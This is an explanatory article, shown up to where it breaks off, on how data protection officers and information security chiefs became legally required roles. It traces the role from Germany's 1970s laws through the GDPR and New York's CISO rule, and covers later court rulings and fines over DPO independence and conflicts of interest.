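# How data protection officers and information security chiefs became required roles, and what that record suggests for AI

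## What does it mean to require a named officer?

A data protection officer (DPO) is the person an organisation names to advise it on data protection law and to monitor whether it complies. A chief information security officer (CISO), or information security chief, is the manager or executive responsible for protecting an organisation's computer systems and the information on them. The two jobs overlap when an attacker steals personal data (information about identifiable people). But much of a DPO's work, such as advising on whether an employer may read staff email, does not involve an attacker.

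Many organisations choose to appoint these officers, while others are under a mandate, a legal duty to fill the post. The best-known DPO mandate is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. The mandate covers public bodies, and also organisations whose core activities involve monitoring people, or handling sensitive data such as health records, on a large scale. Mandates for security chiefs tend to come from rules for particular sectors. The New York State Department of Financial Services, for instance, requires most of the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to name a CISO, and its *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) sets out the CISO's duties.

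The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, cites 2023 research that found more than 700,000 organisations had registered a DPO (*2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*, 2024). There may be fewer DPOs than that, since one DPO may serve several organisations. For the United States, *From Humble Beginnings* (Vasquez, 2024) gives a jobs website's estimate of about 7,500 working CISOs.

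### Two decisions on an ordinary day

Suppose a university research group asks a hospital for ten years of patient records to study why some people return within a month of discharge. The hospital is the controller, the body that "determines the purposes and means of the processing of personal data", as defined in *Legal definitions*, a glossary from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. It almost certainly has a DPO. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that preceded the Board, used hospitals as an example in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016). It reasoned that a hospital cannot treat people safely without processing health data, so it must designate (formally name) a DPO.

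Sharing health records on this scale calls for a data protection impact assessment. The hospital describes the plan, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks to patients and the measures that would reduce them. It must ask the DPO for advice during the assessment. The DPO might reply that the study needs diagnoses and admission dates but no names or addresses, and that the contract should bar the researchers from passing the data on.

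Management can reject that advice. The Article 29 Working Party tells controllers to record their reasons for rejecting it and to let the DPO take the disagreement to the top of the organisation. If the assessment shows a high risk that the hospital cannot reduce, the hospital must consult its supervisory authority, the public regulator that enforces data protection law, before it shares any data. If the authority thinks the plan is unlawful, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in a complex case, and it can also use its enforcement powers. The DPO never approves or forbids the transfer, and the hospital is responsible if it is unlawful.

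Suppose a software supplier announces a serious flaw in the server that a New York bank uses to handle customers' payments, and publishes a patch. Installing the patch tonight would stop payments for two hours, with a small chance that the system would not restart cleanly. Waiting for the Sunday maintenance window would keep payments running but leave the flaw unpatched for four days.

This decision falls within the CISO's job. The New York rule sets no fixed number of days for patching. It requires firms to "timely remediate vulnerabilities" and deal with the riskiest first, which leaves room for judgement. The CISO could insist on patching tonight, or could block outside connections to the server and wait for Sunday. Waiting means accepting some risk, which regulators allow. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a comparable rule on financial businesses such as payday lenders and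 car dealers. When it introduced the current version in *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), the FTC accepted that a firm may leave a risk in place if an incident is very unlikely, if the consequences would be minimal, or if fixing it would cost far more than it is worth. The CISO still has to persuade the head of payments, and must tell the board or senior officers promptly if the problem is material.

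### Informal, professionalised, mandated

Someone handles privacy and security whether or not the law requires a named officer. At the informal stage, this work is part of another job, as when a hospital's lawyer answers privacy questions or a system administrator installs patches when there is time. Vasquez describes early security leads like this, IT managers and administrators who were mainly concerned with passwords and physical access.

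A duty becomes professionalised when it has its own title, a recognised body of knowledge and a job market. Professional certificates appear, such as the CISSP in security, and employers create the post because they expect it to be useful. The post becomes mandated when the law requires employers to have it.

A duty need not pass through these stages in order. The FTC's draft rule used the title "CISO", which alarmed small firms. A speaker at the commission's workshop put the average salary between $180,000 and more than $400,000. The commission answered that it had never meant to require such a hire. The final rule uses the term "Qualified Individual" and requires no particular education, experience or certificate. A car dealer may designate a suitable employee it already has, or share an outside "virtual CISO" with other firms. So the law can mandate the duty in businesses that have never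 had a security profession to draw on.

The GDPR is stricter, since a DPO must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, but it too leaves the choice of qualification to the employer. An organisation that voluntarily designates a DPO must follow all the rules that apply to a compulsory one. The Article 29 Working Party advises firms that want a privacy adviser without those obligations to make clear that the person is not a DPO. A chief privacy officer may therefore do similar work without a DPO's legal standing.

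### Three designs for a named person

Laws that require a named person differ in what they want from that person. Three designs matter for the comparison with AI.

| Design | Who decides | Who checks | Who bears the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adviser and monitor (the DPO under the GDPR) | The controller's management | The DPO from inside, the supervisory authority from outside | The organisation; the DPO is not personally responsible for its breaches of the GDPR |
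| Operational owner (the CISO under New York's rule) | The CISO, within the budget and authority that management allows | The board, the regulator and, at the largest firms, independent auditors | The firm, under this rule |
| Executive who signs for compliance (New York's annual filing) | The chief executive and the CISO, who choose which statement they can truthfully sign | The regulator, which can inspect five years of supporting records | The firm, under this rule; false or misleading information counts against it |

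The DPO's lack of decision-making power is deliberate, because people are poor at checking their own decisions. Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR protect the DPO from instructions and from dismissal for doing the job, but a DPO may not also hold a position that involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. The Article 29 Working Party lists the chief executive and the heads of marketing, human resources and IT as positions likely to conflict with the role.

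The New York State Department of Financial Services defines the CISO as the person responsible for "overseeing and implementing" the security programme and enforcing the security policy. Unlike a DPO, the CISO therefore builds the defences and then reports on how well they work. The rule does not protect the CISO from instructions or dismissal as a DPO is protected, and relies on other checks. The board must understand security well enough to oversee it, and must review management's reports and confirm that the programme has enough resources. The largest firms must also arrange independent audits, though their own internal auditors may carry these out. A firm can hire its CISO from an outside supplier, but it stays responsible for compliance and must name a senior person to supervise the supplier.

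By 15 April each year, a New York firm must file a document signed by both its highest-ranking executive and its CISO. In it, the firm either certifies that it "materially complied" with the rule during the previous calendar year or admits that it did not. A firm that did not comply must identify the sections concerned and either give a timetable for repair or confirm that the repair is complete. If flaws like the one in the payment server stayed open for months, even a chief executive who has never heard of that server has a reason to ask about it before signing.

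A firm with fewer than 20 staff need not appoint a CISO, but it must still file each year, and the senior officer responsible for security signs the filing with the chief executive. The GDPR requires no such yearly signature from the DPO or anyone else.

### The case for naming someone, and the doubt

Lawmakers' most common argument for requiring a single named officer is that when several people share a task, each can assume that another has done it. The FTC's earlier rule let a firm name an "employee or employees" to coordinate security. The new rule requires a single person, which the FTC believed would clarify reporting lines and avoid gaps in responsibility. The FTC cited Equifax, the credit reporting company that suffered a huge breach in 2017. A congressional committee had found that two people there divided the security job and reported to different executives, and that this split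 contributed to the failures. Trade associations objected that firms should be free to spread the work among staff with different strengths. The commission answered that firms still can, as long as one person has ultimate responsibility.

Another reason to require an officer is to bring expertise into the organization. A DPO can sit in on the hospital's planning meeting, which a regulator cannot do, and the European Data Protection Board sees value in an expert who takes part in planning and decisions. Lawmakers also want the regulator to have someone to call, so the GDPR makes the DPO the authority's contact point. It also lets patients, customers and employees approach the DPO directly about their data.

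The rules also give the officer access to the organization's leaders. A DPO reports directly to the highest level of management, and a New York CISO must report to the board in writing at least once a year. The FTC expected the board reports it requires to make senior managers more aware of security, and so more likely to pay for it.

The doubt about requiring a named officer is that the post is easy to create and easy to ignore. The employer picks the officer, pays the salary and sets the budget, and can technically meet many mandates by putting a name on a form. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New NYDFS Regulations Elevate the Role of the Chief Information Security Officer*, a law firm's commentary on the proposed amendment, reports the New York regulator's concern that CISOs lacked the visibility or authority to influence spending, and describes that concern as justified.

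The US car dealers' association told the FTC that a single responsible person might improve accountability, but that better accountability does not improve security. The FTC disagreed, arguing that accountability leads managers to give security the attention and money it needs, and that a person with clear responsibility has a reason to improve the programme. This reasoning is plausible, but each step can fail. Managers may listen but decline to fund security, or fund the wrong things. The Article 29 Working Party called appointing a DPO only "a first step", to be followed by enough autonomy and resources to do the job. Without them, the result may be symbolic compliance, in which an organisation sets up structures that appear to follow the law but does not change the conduct the law targets.

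### Outputs and outcomes

Judging whether a post works requires separating its outputs from its outcomes. Outputs are what the officer produces, such as policies, training courses, impact assessments and reports to the board. Outcomes are what happens to people, such as a harm avoided or a right respected. At the hospital, the DPO's written advice is an output, and the outcome is that researchers never receive the addresses they did not need.

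Legal texts mix requirements about outcomes with requirements about procedures and documents. The GDPR obliges a controller "to ensure and to be able to demonstrate" that it processes data lawfully, which requires both the outcome and documents to prove it. New York's filing concerns compliance with a rule that consists largely of required measures, such as written policies, yearly penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), restricted access and tested backups. A bank that took these measures could truthfully certify compliance for a year in which a skilled attacker got through, and one that neglected them would have to admit it even if it was never attacked.

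Four outcomes would count as success for these posts: fewer breaches, less harm from each breach, lawful processing, and respect for people's rights. A breach does less harm if, for example, a bank notices it early, restores its systems from backups or had already encrypted the stolen files. Lawful processing is separate from the first two, since a hospital can guard a database perfectly and still have no right to use it as it does. Respect for rights includes giving a patient a copy of her record when she asks for it. A CISO mainly affects breaches and their damage. A DPO has some influence on those too, but much of the job concerns lawfulness and rights.

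Breaches are the easiest of these to count, because the law requires organisations to report them. Under the GDPR, a controller must notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the count can rise after a new security chief installs better monitoring, because it may detect intrusions that would have gone unnoticed. There is no comparable report when a hospital sends researchers more patient data than they need. The patients may never find out, and regulators learn of such cases mainly through complaints and inspections.

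## How did the data protection officer spread from Germany to the whole EU?

The first official with this title held a public post, not a company one. On 7 October 1970 the West German state of Hesse passed the first data protection act in the world, according to its data protection authority, HBDI (2023). Public offices were moving their records onto computers, and the state government was determined to modernise its administration, as Hassemer recalls in *Über die absehbare Zukunft des Datenschutzes*. The act created a commissioner to monitor how the authorities handled citizens' data. The state parliament elected the first commissioner on 8 June 1971, and he took office the same day, according to his first activity report (LfD Hessen, 1972). He was Willi Birkelbach, who served until 1975, according to the City of Wiesbaden's encyclopedia entry *Hessian Data Protection Officer (HDSB)*.

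Birkelbach was independent of the offices he monitored. The idea of putting an officer inside each organisation came later, with federal law. German uses almost the same title for both jobs, which still causes confusion.

### The 1977 act

The federal government was slow to follow Hesse. *The German Federal Data Protection Act of 1977* (Riccardi, 1983) reports that the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, asked for general rules in 1969, but that as late as 1971 the government's official position was that existing laws protected privacy well enough. A bill reached parliament in 1973 and spent more than three years in committees, hearings and talks between the two chambers. Even supporters of the resulting act would call it only an acceptable compromise.

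The Federal Data Protection Act of 27 January 1977 covered private firms as well as federal authorities, and its section 28 set the first thresholds for appointing an officer. The official text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Mißbrauch personenbezogener Daten bei der Datenverarbeitung* (1977), required an officer at firms that processed personal data automatically and normally had at least five employees ("mindestens fünf Arbeitnehmer") permanently doing so. For firms that processed data by other means, such as card files, the threshold was twenty employees. (Riccardi mistakenly gives the lower figure as "more than five".) Only employees who handled personal data counted, so a factory with 400 workers and three payroll clerks at a computer fell below the threshold.

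Firms had to appoint the officer in writing within one month of starting business or risk a fine of up to 50,000 Deutschmarks. Businesses that processed data commercially for others, such as credit agencies and computing bureaus, had to appoint an officer whatever their size. These duties took effect on 1 July 1977, six months before most of the act did.

This text already contains much of the modern role. The officer needed expertise and reliability, reported directly to the head of the firm, took no instructions on how to apply data protection expertise, and could not be disadvantaged for doing the job. The work included keeping an overview of the firm's data, monitoring the programs that processed it, and training staff. Riccardi calls the position "equivocal" because the officer was part of the company but had to uphold data protection against it when the two conflicted.

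Federal authorities had no such internal officer. They had to organise their own compliance, and a new Federal Commissioner, based on the same idea as Hesse's commissioner, oversaw them.

### An officer instead of a filing

Germany mostly relied on an officer inside each firm to keep track of how it used personal data, with the regulator stepping in when something went wrong. Another option was to make firms register each use with the regulator.

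In 1977 the choice was still implicit. A firm that processed data for its own purposes filed nothing with the state. Its officer kept the overview, and the supervisory authority could examine it only after a person had given evidence of a violation or the officer had asked for help. Even then, Riccardi notes, the authority could not order the firm to change anything. Commercial data businesses had to register with the authority as well as appoint an officer.

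Germany's leading business associations defended this arrangement in a 1993 statement. According to *Grundlagen des Rechtsinstituts des Datenschutzbeauftragten*, a German legal study, they argued that an internal officer knows a company's particular problems better than a public authority, can react faster, and gets less in the way of technical innovation. The first two points are plausible, but the associations also represented firms that preferred to avoid state inspection. The study accepts the advantages but adds that the state must not give up its own powers of control altogether.

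From 1977, German law freed the company data protection officer from instructions, but the state authorities that supervised private firms remained under government control. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that this control violated the requirement that the authorities be completely independent.

The European Commission left the data protection officer out of its first draft of common data protection rules, in July 1990, and out of its amended proposal of October 1992. German lawyers feared that the post was about to disappear. The final Data Protection Directive of 1995 allowed for it. (A directive sets goals that each member state must write into its own law.) Article 18 required controllers to notify the supervisory authority before they started automated processing. Member states could waive or simplify that duty for processing unlikely to harm people's rights, or where the controller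 appointed a "personal data protection official". The official had to independently ensure that the organisation applied the law, and keep the register of processing that the authority would otherwise have held.

Germany's amended data protection act of 2001 required private firms to notify the authority of automated processing before it began (Bundesministerium des Innern, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG) und anderer Gesetze*, 2001). But registration "shall not apply if the controller has appointed a data protection official", in the wording of an official English translation, *Bundesdatenschutzgesetz (BDSG)* (2010). This exception did not cover businesses that stored data commercially to pass it on.

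Most German firms did not really have a choice between filing and appointing an officer. A firm with five or more people handling data had to appoint an officer anyway, which also exempted it from filing. A smaller firm could skip both if it had each person's consent or needed the data for a contract. Only small firms that met neither condition had to choose.

The exchange moved some of the regulator's work inside the firm. If processing carried special risks, for example because it involved health data or evaluating people's abilities, the officer had to check it before it began and consult the authority when in doubt. The officer also had to give anyone who asked most of the information that a public register would have contained.

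The 2001 amendment probably explains why the duty to appoint officers is often misdated. An article on the German experience from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who work in privacy, dates the duty to 2001, but it was already in the 1977 text. The amendment added the explicit exchange, a duty on public bodies to appoint officers, and the express option of hiring one from outside. LfD Niedersachsen, the regulator in Lower Saxony, describes the amendment as the first uniform set of rules for public and private organisations. A Bundestag committee warned in a report that year that some authorities might need more staff as a result.

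A 2001 reform also changed the officer's duty. The 1977 act required the officer to "ensure" (*sicherstellen*) that the firm followed the law, a demanding task for someone who could not give orders. From 2001 the officer had to "work towards" (*hinwirken auf*) compliance, which is closer to the advising and monitoring role in the GDPR. The same reform let the supervisory authority inspect firms at any time, without waiting for a complaint.

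In 2006 German lawmakers exempted more small firms by raising the threshold for automated processing from five people to ten. In 2009 they gave internal officers a right to further training and special protection against dismissal until a year after they left the post.

### Voluntary officers and the EU's own institutions

Other countries used Article 18 to make appointing an officer optional. *Grundlagen des Rechtsinstituts des Datenschutzbeauftragten* notes that Sweden and the Netherlands let an organisation drop its filings if it appointed one.

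France created its own version of the data protection officer, the *correspondant informatique et libertés*, in an August 2004 law, and settled the details by decree in October 2005. An organisation that appointed a correspondent no longer had to declare its ordinary processing to the CNIL, the French regulator. Instead, the correspondent kept a list of the processing and showed it to anyone who asked. Riskier processing still needed the CNIL's authorisation, and organisations still had to declare processing if they planned to transfer the data outside the EU. The correspondent worked independently and could take problems to the CNIL, and the employer could not punish them for doing the job.

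A French company could appoint a correspondent and file less, or decline and go on filing as before. A bank with hundreds of systems to declare could save a lot of work by appointing one, while a small shop with one customer list had little to gain. By the time the GDPR replaced the scheme in 2018, France had about 5,000 correspondents.

The EU required the post in its own institutions before requiring it of anyone else. Regulation 45/2001, adopted in December 2000, obliged every Community institution and body of any size, such as the Commission or the Parliament, to appoint at least one DPO. Departments notified the DPO of their data processing. The DPO kept a public register of it and passed the riskier cases to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for EU institutions. DPOs served terms of two to five years, up to a total of ten. An institution could dismiss a DPO early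 only with the Supervisor's consent.

### Four answers to one question

By 2012 the rules on DPOs differed from country to country. Germany required most firms of any size to appoint one, and Hungary and Slovakia required certain controllers to do so. France made the role optional, and countries such as the UK only advised firms to have a DPO. In January 2012 the Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state, so it had to specify who needed a DPO.

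The same proposal abolished general notification for everybody, which the Commission expected to save businesses about €130 million a year. Since nobody would have to file, organisations would no longer gain an exemption by appointing an officer. Supporters now had to justify the post by the work the officer would do, and lawmakers had to decide which organisations processed data in ways that made that work necessary.

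| Text | Private organisations that had to appoint a DPO |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, January 2012 | Enterprises with 250 or more employees, and any whose core activities required regular and systematic monitoring of people |
| Parliament's position, March 2014 | Those processing data on more than 5,000 people in any 12 months, and those whose core activities involved monitoring, sensitive data, or certain other data held in large filing systems |
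| Council's position, June 2015 | None, unless other EU law or national law required it |
| Final GDPR, April 2016 | Those whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and any others that national law adds |

The Commission's threshold of 250 employees matched the EU's existing line between medium-sized and large firms. It was easy to apply and spared small businesses, but it was a poor guide to how much sensitive data a firm handled. A construction company with 300 workers, payroll files and a few hundred customer records would have needed a DPO, while a fertility clinic with 30 staff and 6,000 patients would not, unless its care of patients counted as monitoring.

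Parliament based the requirement on how many people's data an organisation processed. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green who steered the bill through Parliament, first suggested a threshold of 500 people a year, and his committee raised it to 5,000. Under this test, the clinic would have needed a DPO and the construction company would not. The test's weakness was that it treated 6,000 names on a newsletter list much like 6,000 medical files. Parliament's text also kept part of the German exchange. Before starting risky processing, an organisation with a DPO would consult the DPO, and only an organisation without one would have to go to the supervisory authority.

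The Council, which represents the national governments, wanted to let each country decide whether to require a DPO. Its text said that organisations, including public authorities, "may" appoint one. Because there would be no filings to waive, this voluntary option would have been much weaker than the French one. Axel Freiherr von dem Bussche, a German lawyer quoted by the IAPP, described hostility among companies "in the Anglo-Saxon world", which considered an internal officer a waste of money and feared a "loose cannon" they could not control. Governments heard the same complaints.

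Negotiators for the three institutions agreed on the final test in December 2015. It dropped both numbers and was based on the type of processing, while public authorities (other than courts acting as courts) had to appoint a DPO in every case. The clinic almost certainly needs one because health data are central to its work, although "large scale" has no fixed number. The construction company does not need one under EU law. The Council kept part of its position through a clause that lets member states require more. Germany used the clause to keep its headcount rule, so a construction company there could still need a DPO if enough of its office staff work with personal data. The federal government now plans to end that rule.

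Von dem Bussche called the resulting rule "a compromise" from the German point of view. It follows risk better than a headcount does, because it covers a ten-person company that tracks the movements of a million phone users. But it is also less certain. Any manager can count employees, while deciding whether processing is "large scale" or part of the organisation's "core activities" takes legal judgement, often from the sort of expert the organisation has not yet appointed.

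### A profession forms

In Germany the legal duty came first, and the profession developed around it. The Gesellschaft für Datenschutz und Datensicherung, an association for data protection and data security, published an English translation of the act in 1977. The BvD, a professional association for the officers, followed in 1989. The act required "expertise" without defining it, which created a market for courses that these associations helped to supply.

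Early appointments were often poor. Von dem Bussche recalled that companies at first "took anyone who was close enough to the door of the board", and that colleagues laughed at officers who knew nothing about the subject. He thought Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about mass surveillance had made firms take the job more seriously and hire more full-time professionals. Thomas Spaeing, who headed the BvD, told the IAPP that officers still came from many backgrounds, that pay varied widely, and that some firms above the threshold had not appointed anyone. Both men earned their living in the field and neither gave figures, but Spaeing had little reason to exaggerate how many firms ignored the law.

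Spaeing saw an advantage in the mix of backgrounds. He said lawyers usually know little about IT or business processes, while programmers find the law difficult. A good officer needs some knowledge of all three, and an experienced employee may learn the law more easily than an outside lawyer can learn how the company works.

Elsewhere the profession could grow without a mandate. The IAPP began in the United States in 2000, when large companies were voluntarily appointing chief privacy officers. It held its first examination for the Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP) certificate in 2004 and later added a European version, the CIPP/E. French correspondents formed an association in 2004, as their post was being written into law. In 2011 the French and German associations joined Dutch and Spanish ones in a European confederation, in time for the GDPR negotiations.

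The GDPR made DPO training a much larger business. Employers have to judge a DPO's expertise for themselves, and courses and certificates gave them evidence to cite. Spain's regulator set up a voluntary certification scheme in 2017, and the CNIL approved standards for another in 2018. A certificate is evidence that a person passed an exam or met an experience requirement, but not that the employer gives them enough time or listens to their advice.

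### Counting officers and counting organisations

The most widely repeated figures for the growth of the post come from the IAPP. In April 2016 it estimated that the GDPR would require at least 28,000 DPOs. That November it raised the figure to at least 75,000 worldwide, including about 9,000 in the United States, because the GDPR also covers foreign organisations that offer goods to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. In May 2019, a year after the GDPR began to apply, it estimated from regulators' figures that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered a DPO. The European Data Protection Board's figure of more than 700,000 came from research in 2023.

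The figures from 28,000 to 700,000 are not one continuous series, because the 2016 forecasts counted data protection officers (DPOs), while the later figures count organisations that had registered one. Companies in a group may share a DPO, as may public authorities, and a consultant who serves forty village councils counts as one officer but forty registrations.

In France, the CNIL reported in September 2018 that 24,500 organisations had designated a DPO and that about 13,000 DPOs served them, slightly fewer than two organisations each. If that ratio had held across Europe in 2019, the 500,000 organisations would have had roughly 265,000 officers. This is a rough estimate, because the organisations that registered in the first four months may have differed from those that registered later, and organisations in other countries may share officers more or less often.

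Shared officers therefore explain part of the gap between forecast and outcome, but probably not all of it. Even if all 75,000 forecast officers had worked in Europe, each would have had to serve between six and seven organisations to account for the 2019 figure. The IAPP had also presented its forecasts as minimums. Many organisations appointed a DPO because national law required it, or because they were unsure whether the EU test covered them.

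None of these counts measures how much work the officers do. Von dem Bussche described outside DPOs in Germany who received 150 euros a month for doing nothing, while both they and the company believed that the company was complying with the law. Such a company counts as one organisation in the total, the same as a hospital with a full-time DPO.

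## What powers and protections does the GDPR give a data protection officer?

The same rules apply to every DPO, whether full-time or nominal. Articles 37 to 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) set out who must designate a DPO, how the organisation must treat that person, and what the DPO must do. The fullest official guide to these articles is WP 243, which the Article 29 Working Party revised in April 2017 and the European Data Protection Board later endorsed.

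### Article 37: who must designate a DPO

A city council must have a DPO simply because it is a "public authority or body", however much data it holds. National law decides what counts as a public body, and a private company that runs the council's buses usually does not. The Working Party recommends that such a company designate a DPO anyway, because passengers often have as little choice about their data as residents do. If the company tracks journeys through travel cards, it probably must designate one.

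Suppose a private chain runs eleven clinics with 90,000 patients. Its case turns on "core activities", "large scale" and "special categories" of data, the GDPR's term for sensitive data such as health records. The chain could argue that its core activity is treating people, but the Working Party's reasoning about hospitals defeats that argument. (Its payroll would not count, however many staff it had, because paying people only supports the main business.)

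The remaining test is whether the processing is large scale, which the Working Party judges by how many people the data concern, how much data there is, how long the processing lasts and how wide an area it covers. Under its guidelines, a hospital's patient records are large scale and a single doctor's are not, with "a large grey zone" between them. A chain of eleven clinics is much closer to the hospital, while a practice of four doctors would be hard to classify. The chain can appoint one DPO for all its clinics if each can easily reach that person.

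The test's 2016 wording referred to sensitive data "and" criminal records, which, read literally, would have exempted any clinic that held no criminal records. The Working Party told organisations to read "and" as "or".

A small bakery with a loyalty card does not need a DPO under EU law. If the baker stamps a paper card with no name on it, the scheme involves no personal data. If an app logs each purchase against a customer's name, the bakery may well be carrying out "regular and systematic monitoring", since the Working Party lists loyalty programmes as a possible example. But the bakery's core activity is selling bread, and a few hundred regulars in one town are not "large scale".

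The company that runs the app for 2,000 such shops probably does need a data protection officer. It is a processor, meaning it handles data on behalf of other organisations, and Article 37 applies to processors too. Tracking purchases is its core business, and the shops together have a large number of customers. The Working Party reasons the same way about a family-run appliance shop and the firm that supplies its web analytics.

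Article 37 also requires the organisation to publish the DPO's contact details and send them to the supervisory authority. The published details need not include a name, but they must let a patient or an employee reach the DPO without going through another department.

### Article 38: what the organisation owes the DPO

The organisation must involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data. A Belgian telecoms company, whose internal chart for assessing data breaches marked the DPO as "informed" and not "consulted", argued that informing the DPO was enough. In *Décision quant au fond 18/2020 du 28 avril 2020* (2020), the Belgian regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, rejected the argument because telling a DPO about a decision only afterwards would make the role meaningless. It still found no breach of this duty, because in practice the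 DPO analysed the risks independently and advised the business managers before they decided. It was then correct to only inform the DPO of the final decision, since a DPO shares no responsibility for it.

The organisation must also give the DPO the resources the role needs, access to the data and the processing, and the means to keep their knowledge up to date. The GDPR sets no budget or number of hours. The Working Party suggests fixing a percentage of working time for a part-time DPO, because other duties may otherwise take up the time. Half a day a week would probably be too little for an organisation with 90,000 patient records, but a regulator would have to argue that from the circumstances.

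No one may instruct the DPO on how to do the job. According to the Working Party, this means management cannot tell the DPO what result to reach, how to investigate a complaint, how to interpret the law or whether to consult the regulator. The DPO must keep the work confidential but can still seek the regulator's advice.

Regulators also enforce the DPO's direct line to top management. In March 2025 Norway's regulator fined the telecoms company Telenor 4 million kroner, about €350,000, after finding that its DPO had had no direct reporting line for about a year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Datatilsynet issued ruling in its investigation into Telenor over alleged GDPR violations*. MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025) reports that Telenor had also failed to assess the DPO's independence, and that it ended its DPO arrangement after the regulator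 gave notice. The regulator ordered Telenor to assess whether it had to have a DPO at all. An organisation that the GDPR doesn't require to have a DPO can lawfully avoid these duties by dropping the post, so strict rules may lead it to give up an officer it would otherwise have kept.

### Dismissal and the Leistritz case

Article 38 forbids an organisation to dismiss or penalise a DPO "for performing" the DPO's tasks. Blocking a promotion can count as a penalty, and so can threatening a penalty. The protection covers outside consultants as well as employees. But it only bars dismissal for performing those tasks, and an employer can give a different reason.

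The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how far the protection against dismissal goes in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, had made its head of legal affairs its DPO in February 2018. In July it gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource its legal advice and data protection work. German law allows an employer to dismiss a DPO it is required to have only for just cause, meaning facts serious enough to end the contract without notice. The lower courts held that a restructuring did not qualify. The Federal Labour Court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR allowed a national rule stricter than its own.

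The GDPR itself prohibits only dismissals connected with the tasks of the data protection officer (DPO), and does not regulate the rest of the employment relationship. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that member states may add protection as long as it does not undermine the GDPR's aims. A national rule would undermine them if it stopped an employer from dismissing a DPO who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or was not doing the job as the GDPR requires.

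In a country with only the GDPR's minimum protection, Leistritz could therefore have dismissed its DPO if the restructuring was genuine. An employer could also use restructuring as a pretext for dismissing an awkward DPO, and a court would have to determine the real motive. The reasons for a dismissal can be hard to separate. In May 2024 the Brussels labour court found that an employer's complaints about a DPO's conduct and skills had an objective basis, but that the employer had not proved the dismissal was wholly unrelated to the DPO role. Belgium has no statutory compensation for dismissed DPOs, but this one received three months' compensation, according to Mondaq's *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO*.

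Germany's rule largely avoids arguments about motive, but a minority of German legal writers objected that it puts employers under economic pressure to keep a DPO for a long time after designating one.

### Conflicts of interest

A DPO may have other duties, but the organisation must make sure those duties do not create a conflict of interest. Strong job protection becomes a problem if it keeps a DPO with such a conflict in the post.

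That was the issue at X-FAB Dresden, a German company whose DPO also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. In December 2017 X-FAB removed him as DPO at the request of the data protection authority of the state of Thuringia. It repeated the removal on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. He sued to keep the post and won in two courts. The Federal Labour Court then referred the case to the CJEU.

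In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that national law may not protect a DPO from dismissal if a conflict of interest prevents them from working independently. It also held that a DPO cannot have duties that involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO has to review those choices independently. National courts must apply this test case by case, considering the organisation's structure and internal policies.

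The CJEU did not decide whether a works council chair who is also the DPO has a conflict of interest. Its reasoning suggests that the answer depends on the chair's say over how personal data is used, not on rank. A chair does not run the company but may help decide what the works council does with the staff data it receives, and the DPO would have to check that use too.

In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a telecoms company €50,000 over its data protection officer's conflict of interest. The decision does not name the company, but *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO* (2020), a commentary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, identifies it as Proximus, Belgium's largest telecoms operator. The officer was also director of audit, risk and compliance. The company argued that these three departments only gave advice and made no decisions about data processing in the business.

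The Autorité de protection des données replied that the head of a department decides how that department uses personal data, so nobody could independently check those three departments. It was also concerned about confidentiality, because findings from internal audits can lead to an employee's dismissal, and employees may not confide in a DPO who also runs the audits.

This reasoning comes close to barring every head of department from being a DPO, since almost every department handles some personal data. The CJEU's later test is more flexible, because it treats no role as automatically incompatible and requires courts to look at the circumstances. The Belgian company might still have lost under it, because its DPO led three departments and also had to monitor them.

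In September 2022 the Berlin regulator announced a €525,000 fine over a DPO's conflict of interest, described in *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022). The DPO of an e-commerce group's subsidiary was also managing director of two other group companies, which handled the subsidiary's customer service and orders. He was therefore monitoring his own decisions. The fine was not yet final when it was announced.

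The Berlin fine was more than ten times the Belgian one, although the Belgian company was much larger, with a turnover of almost €3.9 billion in 2019. The main difference was the companies' conduct. The Belgian regulator saw no sign of intent, while the Berlin regulator had warned the company in 2021 and found the same person still in the post the next year. An Austrian diagnostic laboratory that made its managing director its DPO was fined €5,000, according to Mondaq's *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO*.

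### Article 39: what the DPO does and cannot do

Article 39 gives the DPO a minimum list of tasks. The DPO informs and advises the organisation and its staff about their legal duties, and monitors whether they follow the law and the organisation's own policies. Monitoring includes audits, staff training and checking who is responsible for what. The DPO also advises on impact assessments when asked, cooperates with the supervisory authority and acts as its contact point. Article 39 requires the DPO to take account of the risks in all these tasks, which in practice means starting with the riskiest processing.

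None of these tasks gives the DPO the power to approve or stop a project, or to order a department to delete data. The DPO's independence covers only the DPO's own work. An organisation may give its DPO extra tasks, such as keeping the register of data processing, but the organisation remains legally responsible for having that register.

The controller remains liable for unlawful processing whatever its DPO advised, so a clinic chain cannot defend itself by showing that its DPO approved the processing. Bad advice does not make the DPO liable in the chain's place, though the chain may have grounds to replace a DPO who lacks the necessary expertise.

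### One impact assessment, from proposal to decision

Suppose the clinic chain wants software that predicts which patients will miss appointments, so that receptionists can double-book those slots. The DPO advises at each step, and management can overrule the advice at most of them.

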